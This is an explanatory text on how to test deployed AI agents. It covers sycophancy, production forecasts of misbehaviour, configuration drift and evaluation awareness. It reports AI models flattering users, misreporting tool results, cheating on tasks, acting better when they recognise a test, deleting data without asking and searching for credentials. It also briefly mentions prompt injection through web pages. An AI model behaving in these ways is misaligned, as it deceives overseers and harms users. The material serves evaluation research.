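None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had not specifically told its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

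OpenAI released the update because its results were good, even though a few people were uneasy about it, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured users' approval, which the new training signal also rewarded. A flattering model would do well on both. A larger trial would have measured approval more precisely without revealing anything more about sycophancy.

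The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear from user feedback and internal signals. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that testers' judgment alone could now block a release over problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the user trial looked good. It planned to let users opt in to early testing and promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations. It acknowledged that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work.

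### What later tests found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, includes tests of emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. A simulated user holds a long conversation with the model, and a grader checks every reply instead of only the last. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, because it built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly.

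An independent test, *FIGS* (2026), measured sycophancy in eight models over 390 scenarios. GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of them with ordinary instructions and 3.1% when instructed to put accuracy first. *FIGS* also has 110 scenarios that test whether a model can still offer support when appropriate. On these, the new instructions raised GPT-6 Astra's failure rate from 0.9% to 15.5%. All eight models became less sycophantic but worse at giving support. A team that measured only sycophancy would have seen a large improvement and missed the decline in support.

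The test must also run for enough turns. In *FIGS*, 94% of the failures that graders cited came after the model's first reply, so a test that ended with that reply would have missed them.

### Listing the behaviours that need a test

Behavioural coverage is the share of important behaviours that a suite tests with at least one task. In *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026) propose a way to calculate it. Experts break each broad requirement into acceptance criteria that a grader can mark "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined" for a single response. They then weight each criterion by the consequences of failure. Coverage is the weighted share of the criteria that the suite tests.

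One example is a chatbot that advises the public during a measles outbreak. "Do not increase transmission risk" is too vague to check, so one criterion is that the chatbot must ask whether the patient has been vaccinated if it doesn't already know. Failing to ask this could do much more harm than failing to ask the patient's name, so this criterion might carry a much heavier weight.

The refund shop might start with five criteria: verifying the customer's identity (weight 5), paying only into an account that belongs to the customer (5), paying the right amount (4), explaining refusals (1) and being polite (1). If its suite tests everything except the ownership of the account, it covers four of the five criteria, or 80%, but its weighted coverage is only 11/16, or 69%, whatever the agent's pass rate.

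A list like this can reveal a missing test only for behaviour that someone has written down. It would have helped with GPT-4o, because the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and comparing its rules with the release tests would have shown that no test covered it.

Developers have to read real conversations to find problems that aren't on any list. OpenAI has language models search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood got worse, then look for anything ChatGPT did to cause it. These conversations are about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. The method probably works less well for sycophancy, since flattery tends to improve people's mood.

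### The usage profile

Once the suite covers the right behaviours, the share of tests given to each one matters. A usage profile lists the kinds of input a system receives and how often each one occurs. John Musa of AT&T Bell Labs developed the idea for conventional software, where engineers call it an operational profile. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993), he recommended dividing development and testing effort according to use. If a deadline then cuts testing short, the most-used functions will have had the most testing.

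The profile also lets engineers use test results to support claims about real use. Briand (2010) says in *INF4290 SRE*, a university lecture on software reliability, that engineers who want to make statements about reliability in the field must test under similar conditions, with cases drawn at random from a model of how people use the software.

Suppose the shop sorts its customers' conversations into three types and measures the agent's pass rate on each.

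| Request | Share of use | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refund for a damaged or unwanted item | 90% | 99% |
| Refund on an order that came in several parcels | 9% | 90% |
| Refund to a new account because the original card has expired | 1% | 60% |

The equal-weight mean of the three pass rates is 83%. The usage-weighted rate multiplies each pass rate by its share of use:

0.90 × 99% + 0.09 × 90% + 0.01 × 60% = 97.8%

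The agent would pass 83% of the tests in a suite with the same number of tasks of each type, although it handles 97.8% of real conversations correctly. The lower figure would be accurate only if customers made all three requests equally often.

### Why the risk manager needs both the weighted rate and the slices

Suppose an update cuts the pass rate on new-account refunds from 60% to 30%. The weighted rate falls by only 0.3 points, to 97.5%, because these requests make up 1% of use. Yet 70 of every 100 customers who request such a refund would get the wrong result, and some of those errors may send money to a thief.

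A change of 0.3 points is also very hard to detect. By Bhardwaj's formula for the number of trials, the shop would need about 44,000 randomly drawn conversations with each version to have a 90% chance of detecting the fall in the weighted rate. If it tested new-account refunds separately, it would need only about 43 trials of each version.

The slices aren't enough on their own either, because the risk manager can't tell from a 60% pass rate on new-account refunds whether to expect 40 failures or 40,000. She also needs the profile, which gives how common each kind of request is. In 10,000 conversations, the original agent fails 220 times: 90 on ordinary refunds, 90 on orders with several parcels and 40 on new accounts. After the update, the total is 250. She can use the weighted rate to help decide how many staff the shop needs to correct errors. The slices show which customers are affected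 and which requests the agent should pass to a person.

Severity is separate from frequency, because a rare request may be the most dangerous one. In *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, a tutorial based on Musa's work, Williams (2014) therefore allocates test cases and testers' time according to both the operational profile and how critical each function is.

The shop can measure both the weighted pass rate and the pass rate for each slice with one set of tests. Suppose it can run 1,000 trials, each on a different conversation. It could draw the conversations at random from the log, which would give it about ten new-account refunds, or it could run about 333 of each type and weight the results afterwards.

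| 1,000 trials | Standard error of the weighted rate | Standard error for new-account refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random from real use | 0.46 points | 15.5 points |
| Equal numbers of each type, then weighted | 0.51 points | 2.7 points |

The second design is almost as precise for the weighted pass rate and nearly six times as precise for the rare request. It works only if the shop knows what share of requests each type makes up and the tasks within each type resemble what customers actually write.

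The weighted rate can also change when the agent hasn't. If a large bank replaces its customers' cards, new-account refunds might rise from 1% to 5% of use while ordinary refunds fall to 86%. The weighted rate would then drop from 97.8% to 96.2%. The shop should use the same weights for both versions when comparing them, and its newest weights when forecasting next month's failures.

### Tests drawn from real conversations

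A developer with enough users can skip the sorting and draw test cases directly from the log, so that each kind of request appears roughly as often as users make it. OpenAI described such "production evaluations" in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues later tested how well the method predicted the behaviour of models in the GPT-5 series.

To forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release, researchers choose users' messages at random from recent conversations and have the model continue from each one. A language model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real replies, so anyone with access to the data can see how accurate the forecast was.

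The sample leaves out much real use. It contains ChatGPT conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It omits temporary chats, OpenAI's employees, business customers on the Enterprise plan, traffic from companies that build on the models, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For technical reasons, it also omits every conversation with an attached file. With the same limitation, the refund shop's tests would exclude every customer who sent a photograph of a cracked kettle.

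### How well the forecasts did

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across the releases studied. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, such a forecast would be about 15 or 7. The table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the actual rates, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
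|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Misreporting of tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. Its forecast was furthest off, by a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation also predicted a slight fall in emotional reliance, one of the problems OpenAI had decided to monitor after the GPT-4o incident, but the rate rose two and a half times.

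Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual set of hard prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, while the hard prompts did so in seven. Hard prompts also can't directly measure how often a model fails in use. GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts about non-violent crime, but in use it gave disallowed help with such requests in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies.

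The simulation did less well against a forecast that requires no testing, which is that each rate will stay the same as it was for the previous model. It was more accurate than that forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours and no better overall. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate for eight, but a developer doesn't know before the release which rates will change that much. Williams and colleagues also improved the simulation and revised their numbers after GPT-5.4 came out, though before looking at the results, so the comparison doesn't quite test a forecast made in advance.

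To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply again to messages from its own users. Any difference from its real replies had to come from the simulation, not from a change in what people asked. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The system card for GPT-6 Astra applies the method to coding agents. OpenAI replayed the last step of 54,218 past jobs by its own staff, choosing jobs that had used at least one tool and whose files it could reconstruct. A monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra, such as deleting stored data without asking, compared with 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. That difference is too large to be chance. As with the shop's Spanish tasks, though, one category got worse while the total improved. GPT-6 Astra searched for passwords and other credentials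 more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety elsewhere, because outside customers use the model differently.

### New tools and new uses

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent's tools have to respond. If an untested agent used the real tools, it could cause the very damage the test was meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the tools. That model can consult the original job, the files as they stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only versions of online services. When a judge had to pick the real run from a pair, it wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time if the imitating model lacked this material and 49.5% if the model had it, which is about the 50% expected from guessing. For GPT-6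 Astra, the figure was 42.6%.

Tests for a new tool can't be modeled on past calls, because there are none. Suppose the shop lets its agent offer store credit. Replaying last month's conversations would show whether the change disrupts ordinary refunds, but no customer in them asks to split a refund between credit and cash, or to convert credit back to cash. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their good results as evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. The shop has to write the store-credit tasks by hand and guess what share of requests each will make up. Once the tool is live, the shop can replace those guesses with shares measured through monitoring.

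The way people use a tool can change even when the tool doesn't, as it did when ChatGPT users turned to it for personal advice. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, offer some evidence on how much old usage data distorts test results. They replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with five recent OpenAI models. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the estimated rates of misbehaviour were on average within a factor of about three of the real rates, which is surprisingly good for data two to three years old. But for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer jobs, such as claiming to have finished work the model had not done, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they contained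 little of the work that people now give to agents.

Even last quarter's data may be too old. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's own adjustments to the system caused some of the variation. They suggest sampling from the most recent conversations.

The method also regenerates only one reply. Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. But a refund depends on the whole conversation, so the shop should still start its tests from the customer's first message, as it does with the Dana test.

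### Failures per what?

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. Developers often define failures carefully but leave the opportunities vague. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses public data on automated cars to show the problems this causes.

California required companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when automated driving stopped and a person took over. Ranking the companies by disengagements per mile could mislead, because each company chose its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy, and the reports left out driving in other states, on private roads and in simulation. The state says it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

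In an invented example, two companies use identical cars, which disengage once every 20,000 miles on motorways and once every 2,000 miles in cities. Each company drives 100,000 miles. The first drives 80% of them on motorways and reports 14 disengagements, while the second drives 80% in cities and reports 41. The second company's cars look about three times worse because the per-mile rate gives motorway and city miles equal weight, even though city miles give the cars more chances to fail.

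The federal road safety agency collects crash reports, but they don't include the number of miles driven. A company that doubles its fleet will report more crashes even if its cars get somewhat safer. Some crashes also appear in several reports, and some companies learn more than others about what happened. Lin and colleagues consider both collections useful for noticing problems and object only to using them to compare systems.

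Studies that measure exposure, such as mileage, provide stronger evidence. One compared crashes over 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's automated cars with benchmarks for human drivers. The comparison is reliable only if the roads and conditions are similar for both groups. It also relied on detailed mileage records that Waymo held, which makes open methods and independent checks more important.

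The refund shop has the same choice of denominator. Suppose an audit finds 30 wrong refunds in a month.

| Divided by | Number in the month | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the agent sent | 10,000 | 0.3% |
| Conversations | 3,000 | 1% |
| Conversations in which someone asked for a refund | 600 | 5% |
| Refunds paid | 200 | 15% |

Each rate is correct, and a manager who wanted to reassure the board could choose the first. The rate per conversation is also easy to change by accident. If the shop's website starts opening a chat window for every visitor, 3,000 more people may say hello and leave. The rate would then fall from 1% to 0.5%, although the agent would still get 15% of its refunds wrong. OpenAI's figures need the same care because Williams and colleagues count misbehaviour per 100,000 replies in a chat, whereas the system card for GPT-6 Astra reports it per coding job, which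 can involve hundreds of tool calls.

Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract", which states what a rate means, before they interpret the data. The contract specifies the ability being measured, the outcome that counts, the opportunities for that outcome, the conditions of use, how the data were collected, and the system or person used for comparison. The shop might define its error rate as the number of wrong refunds its monthly audit finds per 100 refunds paid on orders from its own website, and compare that with the rate for staff who handled similar requests. Wrongful refusals would need a separate rate, calculated per valid request, because the 200 refunds don't include any that the agent refused to pay.

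## Whether the system tested is the system in use

A shop can test the right behaviours in the right proportions and still misjudge its agent, because the agent it tests may differ from the one on its website. Applying a test result to real use assumes that customers get the same system in the same configuration, and that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The first assumption is false if a setting, tool or server differs. The second can be false even when every setting matches, because some models can distinguish tests from real use.

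### What can differ

| Part of the system | In the shop's test | With customers |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The one from June | The one the provider switched to in August |
| Instructions | The refund policy | The policy plus a paragraph that marketing added last week |
| Reasoning effort (how long the model thinks before acting) | High | Medium, for faster replies |
| Tools | A copy of the payment tool that always answers at once | The real tool, which sometimes times out |
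| Memory | Empty | Notes on the customer's earlier complaints |
| Session length | Eight messages in three minutes | Forty messages over two days |
| Serving hardware | One type of chip | Whichever of three types is free |
| Provider route (the company and servers that run the model) | The model's developer | A cloud company that resells it |

Instructions alone can make a large difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but different safeguards. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on Claude.ai, its chat website, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card, Fable 5.1 responded safely in 89% of long conversations about biological weapons on Claude.ai but only 73% through the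 API, the interface that other companies' software uses. The previous model, Fable 5, responded safely in 92% on Claude.ai and 94% through the API, so the gap in one version is a poor guide to the gap in the next.

Even the model can change partway through a conversation. When Fable 5.1's safeguards flag a request, an older model answers instead. In one test, attackers hid instructions in web pages for the agent to read. Of the 29 attacks that succeeded, 21 were against the older model, so a test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed them.

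### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code had got worse. The complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and at first neither the company's tests nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three unrelated changes.

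| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Deletion of old reasoning, with a bug | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Two of the changes overlapped for almost two weeks, and for six days in April none was active. What users noticed therefore depended on the date, the model and how they worked. Together, their reports looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. None of the changes affected the API, so a developer who tested the same models there would have found nothing wrong.

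Anthropic deliberately traded some quality for speed when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort. It had set the default to high in February, and users complained that the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed to freeze. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much faster replies on most tasks, so Anthropic made it the default and explained the change inside the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added reminders that they could raise the setting, but most users kept medium, and Anthropic changed the default back to high on April 7.

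The tests had detected this loss, but Anthropic had misjudged how much users would mind it. Developers can use a pass rate to measure how much is lost in a trade-off, but they can learn only from users whether the trade-off is worth making. Because most people never change a default, the default configuration most needs testing.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation as a record of why it made each change. To make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour, Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, but the caching bug deleted it again on every later turn. As the model lost more of the record of its reasons, it became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

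The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on the company's internal servers. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

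A test suite in which every task runs without a break would never trigger this bug, however many trials it contained. The refund shop's tests would also miss such a bug if all the simulated customers replied within seconds. Real customers go to look for a receipt and come back 90 minutes later. The shop can test this by moving the evaluation harness's clock forward mid-conversation, and it should run the test on the version that customers get.

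Opus 4.7 was wordy, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between actions and 100 in its final answer, unless the task needed more detail. After several weeks of testing showed no regression, Anthropic released the instruction together with the model. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the length instruction.

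One bad result among many evaluations can be due to chance, but a drop in two models is less likely to be, and removing a line has little downside. The original suite may have lacked the right tasks or had too few trials. If the drop was from 80% to 77%, detecting it would take about 3,200 trials of each version, according to Bhardwaj's formula. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's instructions, and to have more of its staff use the exact public version.

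### The serving faults of August and September 2025

A system can also get worse even if its developer changes neither the model nor the product around it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the servers that run Claude.

On August 5, 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going by mistake to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sent more requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because after one request went to a wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too.

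On August 25, a faulty setting on servers with Google's TPU chips caused the model to occasionally pick words that made no sense in context, such as a Thai word in an English answer. The third fault, also from late August, was in the software that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for those chips. The servers used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable next words, and it sometimes returned completely wrong ones for certain batch sizes and settings. A workaround for another problem had hidden this fault since December 2024. Engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause of the other problem.

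Anthropic's tests missed all this partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and still finishes the task. The company also concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules, which limit engineers' access to conversations, made the complaints harder to investigate.

The smaller the share of traffic the routing fault affects, the more trials it takes to detect. Suppose 0.8% of the refund shop's conversations reached a faulty server and every one of them failed. A pass rate of 98% would fall to 97.2%, and the shop would need about 6,500 trials before the fault and 6,500 during it to detect the change reliably. If the share rose to 16%, the pass rate would fall to 82%, and about 58 trials from each period would be enough. In both cases, the shop's test conversations would have to go through the same routing as its customers' conversations, because tests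 that always reached a healthy server would show no decline.

### Version pinning and its limits

A shop can protect itself from some changes by version pinning, where its software requests one fixed version of a model instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer one. Soto Valero (2026), in *Your Model Is a Dependency*, treats a model like any other external software component and advises pinning the instructions, the tools and the index of documents along with it. A company also has to know which AI systems it is running, and the essay cites a survey of 26 large banks in which fewer than half had a central, software-based inventory of them.

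Soto Valero writes that pinning a model's name does not pin the computation behind it. Willison (2025) gives an example in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. Anthropic has said that it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number, but a faulty server upgrade degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours in August 2025 under the same version number. The dates match those of the fault that produced stray Thai words. Pinning lets the shop compare both versions and choose when to switch, but only until the provider retires the old one.

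### Testing through the actual route

Many companies can serve the same open model, and the results may differ. In *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) tested models on 128 office tasks with documents, spreadsheets, charts and databases. They define the system under test as a combination of eight parts, including the model, the provider route, the reasoning effort and the harness, so they treat two systems that differ only in route as different systems. All 18 benchmarks they reviewed report scores by model name.

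The same model weights, at the same numerical precision, scored 26.1 through one provider and 62.3 through another. The first provider rejected any request with more than four images, while some tasks needed 13. The second advertised answers of up to 262,144 tokens but cut them off at 32,768. Stenstrom and colleagues found these limits only after the two runs, so they now check that a provider can run the test before scoring it. It is unclear how much of the gap these limits caused, because each provider had only one run. The tasks were also unusually demanding, and a provider that can't handle 13 images may still work well for short text conversations.

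The refund shop might face the same limit if a customer sends five photographs of a broken kettle. It can run its regression suite through the same account, provider and settings as its live service, and replace only the customer database and the payment tool with copies. This is also the only system it can test, because it rents a model whose weights are private and cannot control the model's route, precision or limits.

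One run before release is not enough, because the servers keep changing afterwards. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The shop could run its 40 regression tasks through the live route every hour. It should also record the configuration of each real conversation, so that it can later check whether customers had the configuration it tested. A staged release, which starts with a small share of customers, can catch some of the remaining differences.

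### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted that models were doing this more often and warned that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. These scores probably overstate how often a model notices a test by itself, because the researchers asked the models directly. The real transcripts came from public sources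 and may not resemble any one company's traffic.

Open models did less well in Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. Of 37 models, 24 beat chance, and the best scored 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people in an earlier study. When the researchers varied the format of a message independently of its purpose, the best score fell to 0.62, and they found that several models had been relying on the typical layout of a benchmark question.

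Model size seems to affect how well models distinguish tests from real use, though estimates of how much vary. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) looked for this distinction in the internal activity of 15 models and found that it grew with size. Nayan and colleagues, who judged models by their answers, found only a weak effect of size and a larger one from training models to follow instructions. A model's internal activity may differ between tests and real use without the difference affecting its answers.

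Models mention the possibility of a test much less often without prompting, and the rate depends on the situation. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it 10 to 15% of the time in Anthropic's audits, which put models in contrived dilemmas, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models. On more ordinary tasks, the rate stayed below 5% for 11 of the 15 models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026). Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that the rate for Chinese models rose from almost zero to near the American level in a few months. These rates are lower bounds on how often models recognise a test, because a model can recognise one without writing that it has.

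### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may behave just as it would have otherwise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that they were being tested. Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of recognition and behaviour across models, and only one of 15 correlations was statistically significant.

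Other studies link recognising a test with safer behaviour. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models with a memory were 2.55 times as likely to recognise a safety test and scored 28.2% higher on it, though the memory may have affected the scores in other ways. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* summarises a study by Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety. Stronger evidence comes from experiments on a model's internals. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker describes how Anthropic suppressed activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

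Tests can also make models look less safe than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI, during long jobs in which the models came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions, and the gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. The refund agent might likewise pay a doubtful claim in a test because it assumes that the test is about being helpful.

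Claude Fable 5.2 seems to react more strongly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a sentence in the prompt said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice spent a few days on this work and used only one task, chosen because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier experiments, and calls the results tentative. They are compatible with those of Hsu and Arnesen, because the added sentence also told the model what the benchmark was measuring.

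Fable 5.2 behaved well on the tempting task but still cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws, so its behaviour on the tempting task would not reliably predict how it behaves in routine work.

Reporting how often a model recognises a test may not show how that recognition affects its behaviour. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its audits and concluded that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

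### When recognition weakens a pass rate

Recognition distorts a pass rate only if it is more common in tests than in use and also changes behaviour. If the conversations are otherwise alike, the test overstates the pass rate in use by:

[*s*(test) − *s*(use)] × [*p*(suspects a test) − *p*(does not)]

Here *s* is the share of conversations in which the agent suspects a test, and *p* is its pass rate with or without that suspicion. Suppose the refund agent suspects a test in 60% of test conversations and 10% of real ones, and passes 99% of the time when it suspects a test and 90% when it doesn't. The shop will measure a pass rate of 95.4%, but the rate in real conversations will be 90.9%. The difference is 4.5 points, which is the 0.5 difference in *s* times the 9-point difference in *p*. If the agent passed equally often either way, the difference would be zero even if it recognised every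 test. If it did worse when it suspected a test, the test would make it look less safe than it is.

A system that recognizes tests can also appear to improve when it hasn't. If a new version identifies 90% of test conversations as likely tests but is otherwise unchanged, its measured pass rate rises to 98.1% while customers notice no difference.

The danger depends on what the test is for. An agent has little reason to handle the cracked kettle differently in a test, since the correct refund is the same. A test of whether it will break a rule when it has the chance is more vulnerable, because the result depends on how it chooses to behave. Tests of ability can also go wrong if the model finds the answers to the test itself. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how the model sometimes recognised a web research benchmark and obtained its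 answers. Those passes don't show that it could have found the information by research.

Some evaluators have declined to draw conclusions from tests that a model recognised. Anthropic left out the full results of one set of scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often wrote that it was in a test (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that refused to issue an assessment for the same reason.

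A developer with real users can measure how differently a system behaves in tests and in real use. OpenAI has started to track the gap between how agents act in safety tests and how they act in comparable real decisions. It also draws tests from real conversations, partly to make them harder to recognise as tests. The refund shop can have the same people grade a random sample of real refund conversations and a sample of similar test conversations. If the agent does clearly worse with customers, the shop should first compare the test and live configurations, because a wrong setting is easier to find and fix than a change in how the model behaves under test.

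## Using test results in risk decisions

The refund shop wants to replace its agent with a version built on a cheaper model. It runs both versions once on each of 2,000 tasks drawn from recent conversations. The old version passes 1,950 (97.5%) and the new one passes 1,940 (97.0%). To decide whether to release the new version, the risk manager also needs to know how much a failure costs and how much loss the shop will accept.

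### Measuring failures and judging them

Evaluation measures how often a system fails, and risk assessment judges whether the organisation can accept those failures. El Filali and Bedar argue that a risk policy is only a declaration unless it is backed by tests, and that an organisation has to understand the risks to decide which score is good enough. They also want people outside engineering to share responsibility for the thresholds, because these can determine when an agent may act without a person's approval.

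The shop's engineers can report that the new version failed 60 of 2,000 tasks. Whether that is too many depends on how much money the shop had to write off, how long its staff spent on corrections and how many customers it lost as a result.

### One release decision

Suppose the cheaper model saves the shop $0.40 per conversation, and an average failure costs it $40. One extra failure in every 100 conversations would cancel the saving. Before the test, the shop therefore set its tolerated loss at one percentage point.

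The new version fails 40 tasks that the old one passed, and passes 30 that the old one failed. Because both versions attempted the same tasks, the standard error of the change depends mainly on those 70:

√(40 + 30 − 10²/2,000) / 2,000 = 0.42 points

The measured change is −0.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −1.3 to +0.3. The interval includes zero, so the shop has not shown that the agent got worse, but it also includes −1, so the loss may not be tolerable. Under Bhardwaj's rules for comparing versions, this result is "inconclusive".

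Given this result, the shop would block the new version under a fixed rule that requires proof that the version has lost less than a point, but release it under a rule that requires objectors to prove that it has got worse. To choose between these rules, the risk manager has to compare the harm from blocking a good version with the harm from releasing a bad one.

The shop handles 20,000 conversations a month, so the cheaper model saves $8,000 a month, and each percentage point of lost pass rate costs the same amount. The table compares four choices with keeping the old version.

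| Choice | If the pass rate has really fallen by 0.5 points | If it has really fallen by 1.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | Gains $4,000 a month | Loses $2,400 a month |
| Refuse the release | Misses a gain of $4,000 a month | Avoids a loss of $2,400 a month |
| Release to 10% of customers | Gains $400 a month | Loses $240 a month |
| Test 12,700 more tasks first | Spends $25,400, then has a 90% chance of confirming that the loss is tolerable | Spends $25,400, then almost certainly refuses |

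The last row assumes that each trial costs $1 and that the two versions keep disagreeing on 3.5% of tasks.

If the risk manager had no opinion about the new version before the test, she should now think there is about a 12% chance that the pass rate has fallen by more than a point. Releasing to everyone is the better choice, with an average gain of $4,000 a month. A perfect test would help only in the 12% of cases where releasing is the wrong choice. Averaged over all cases, it would save about $190 a month, so the extra testing would take 11 years to pay for itself.

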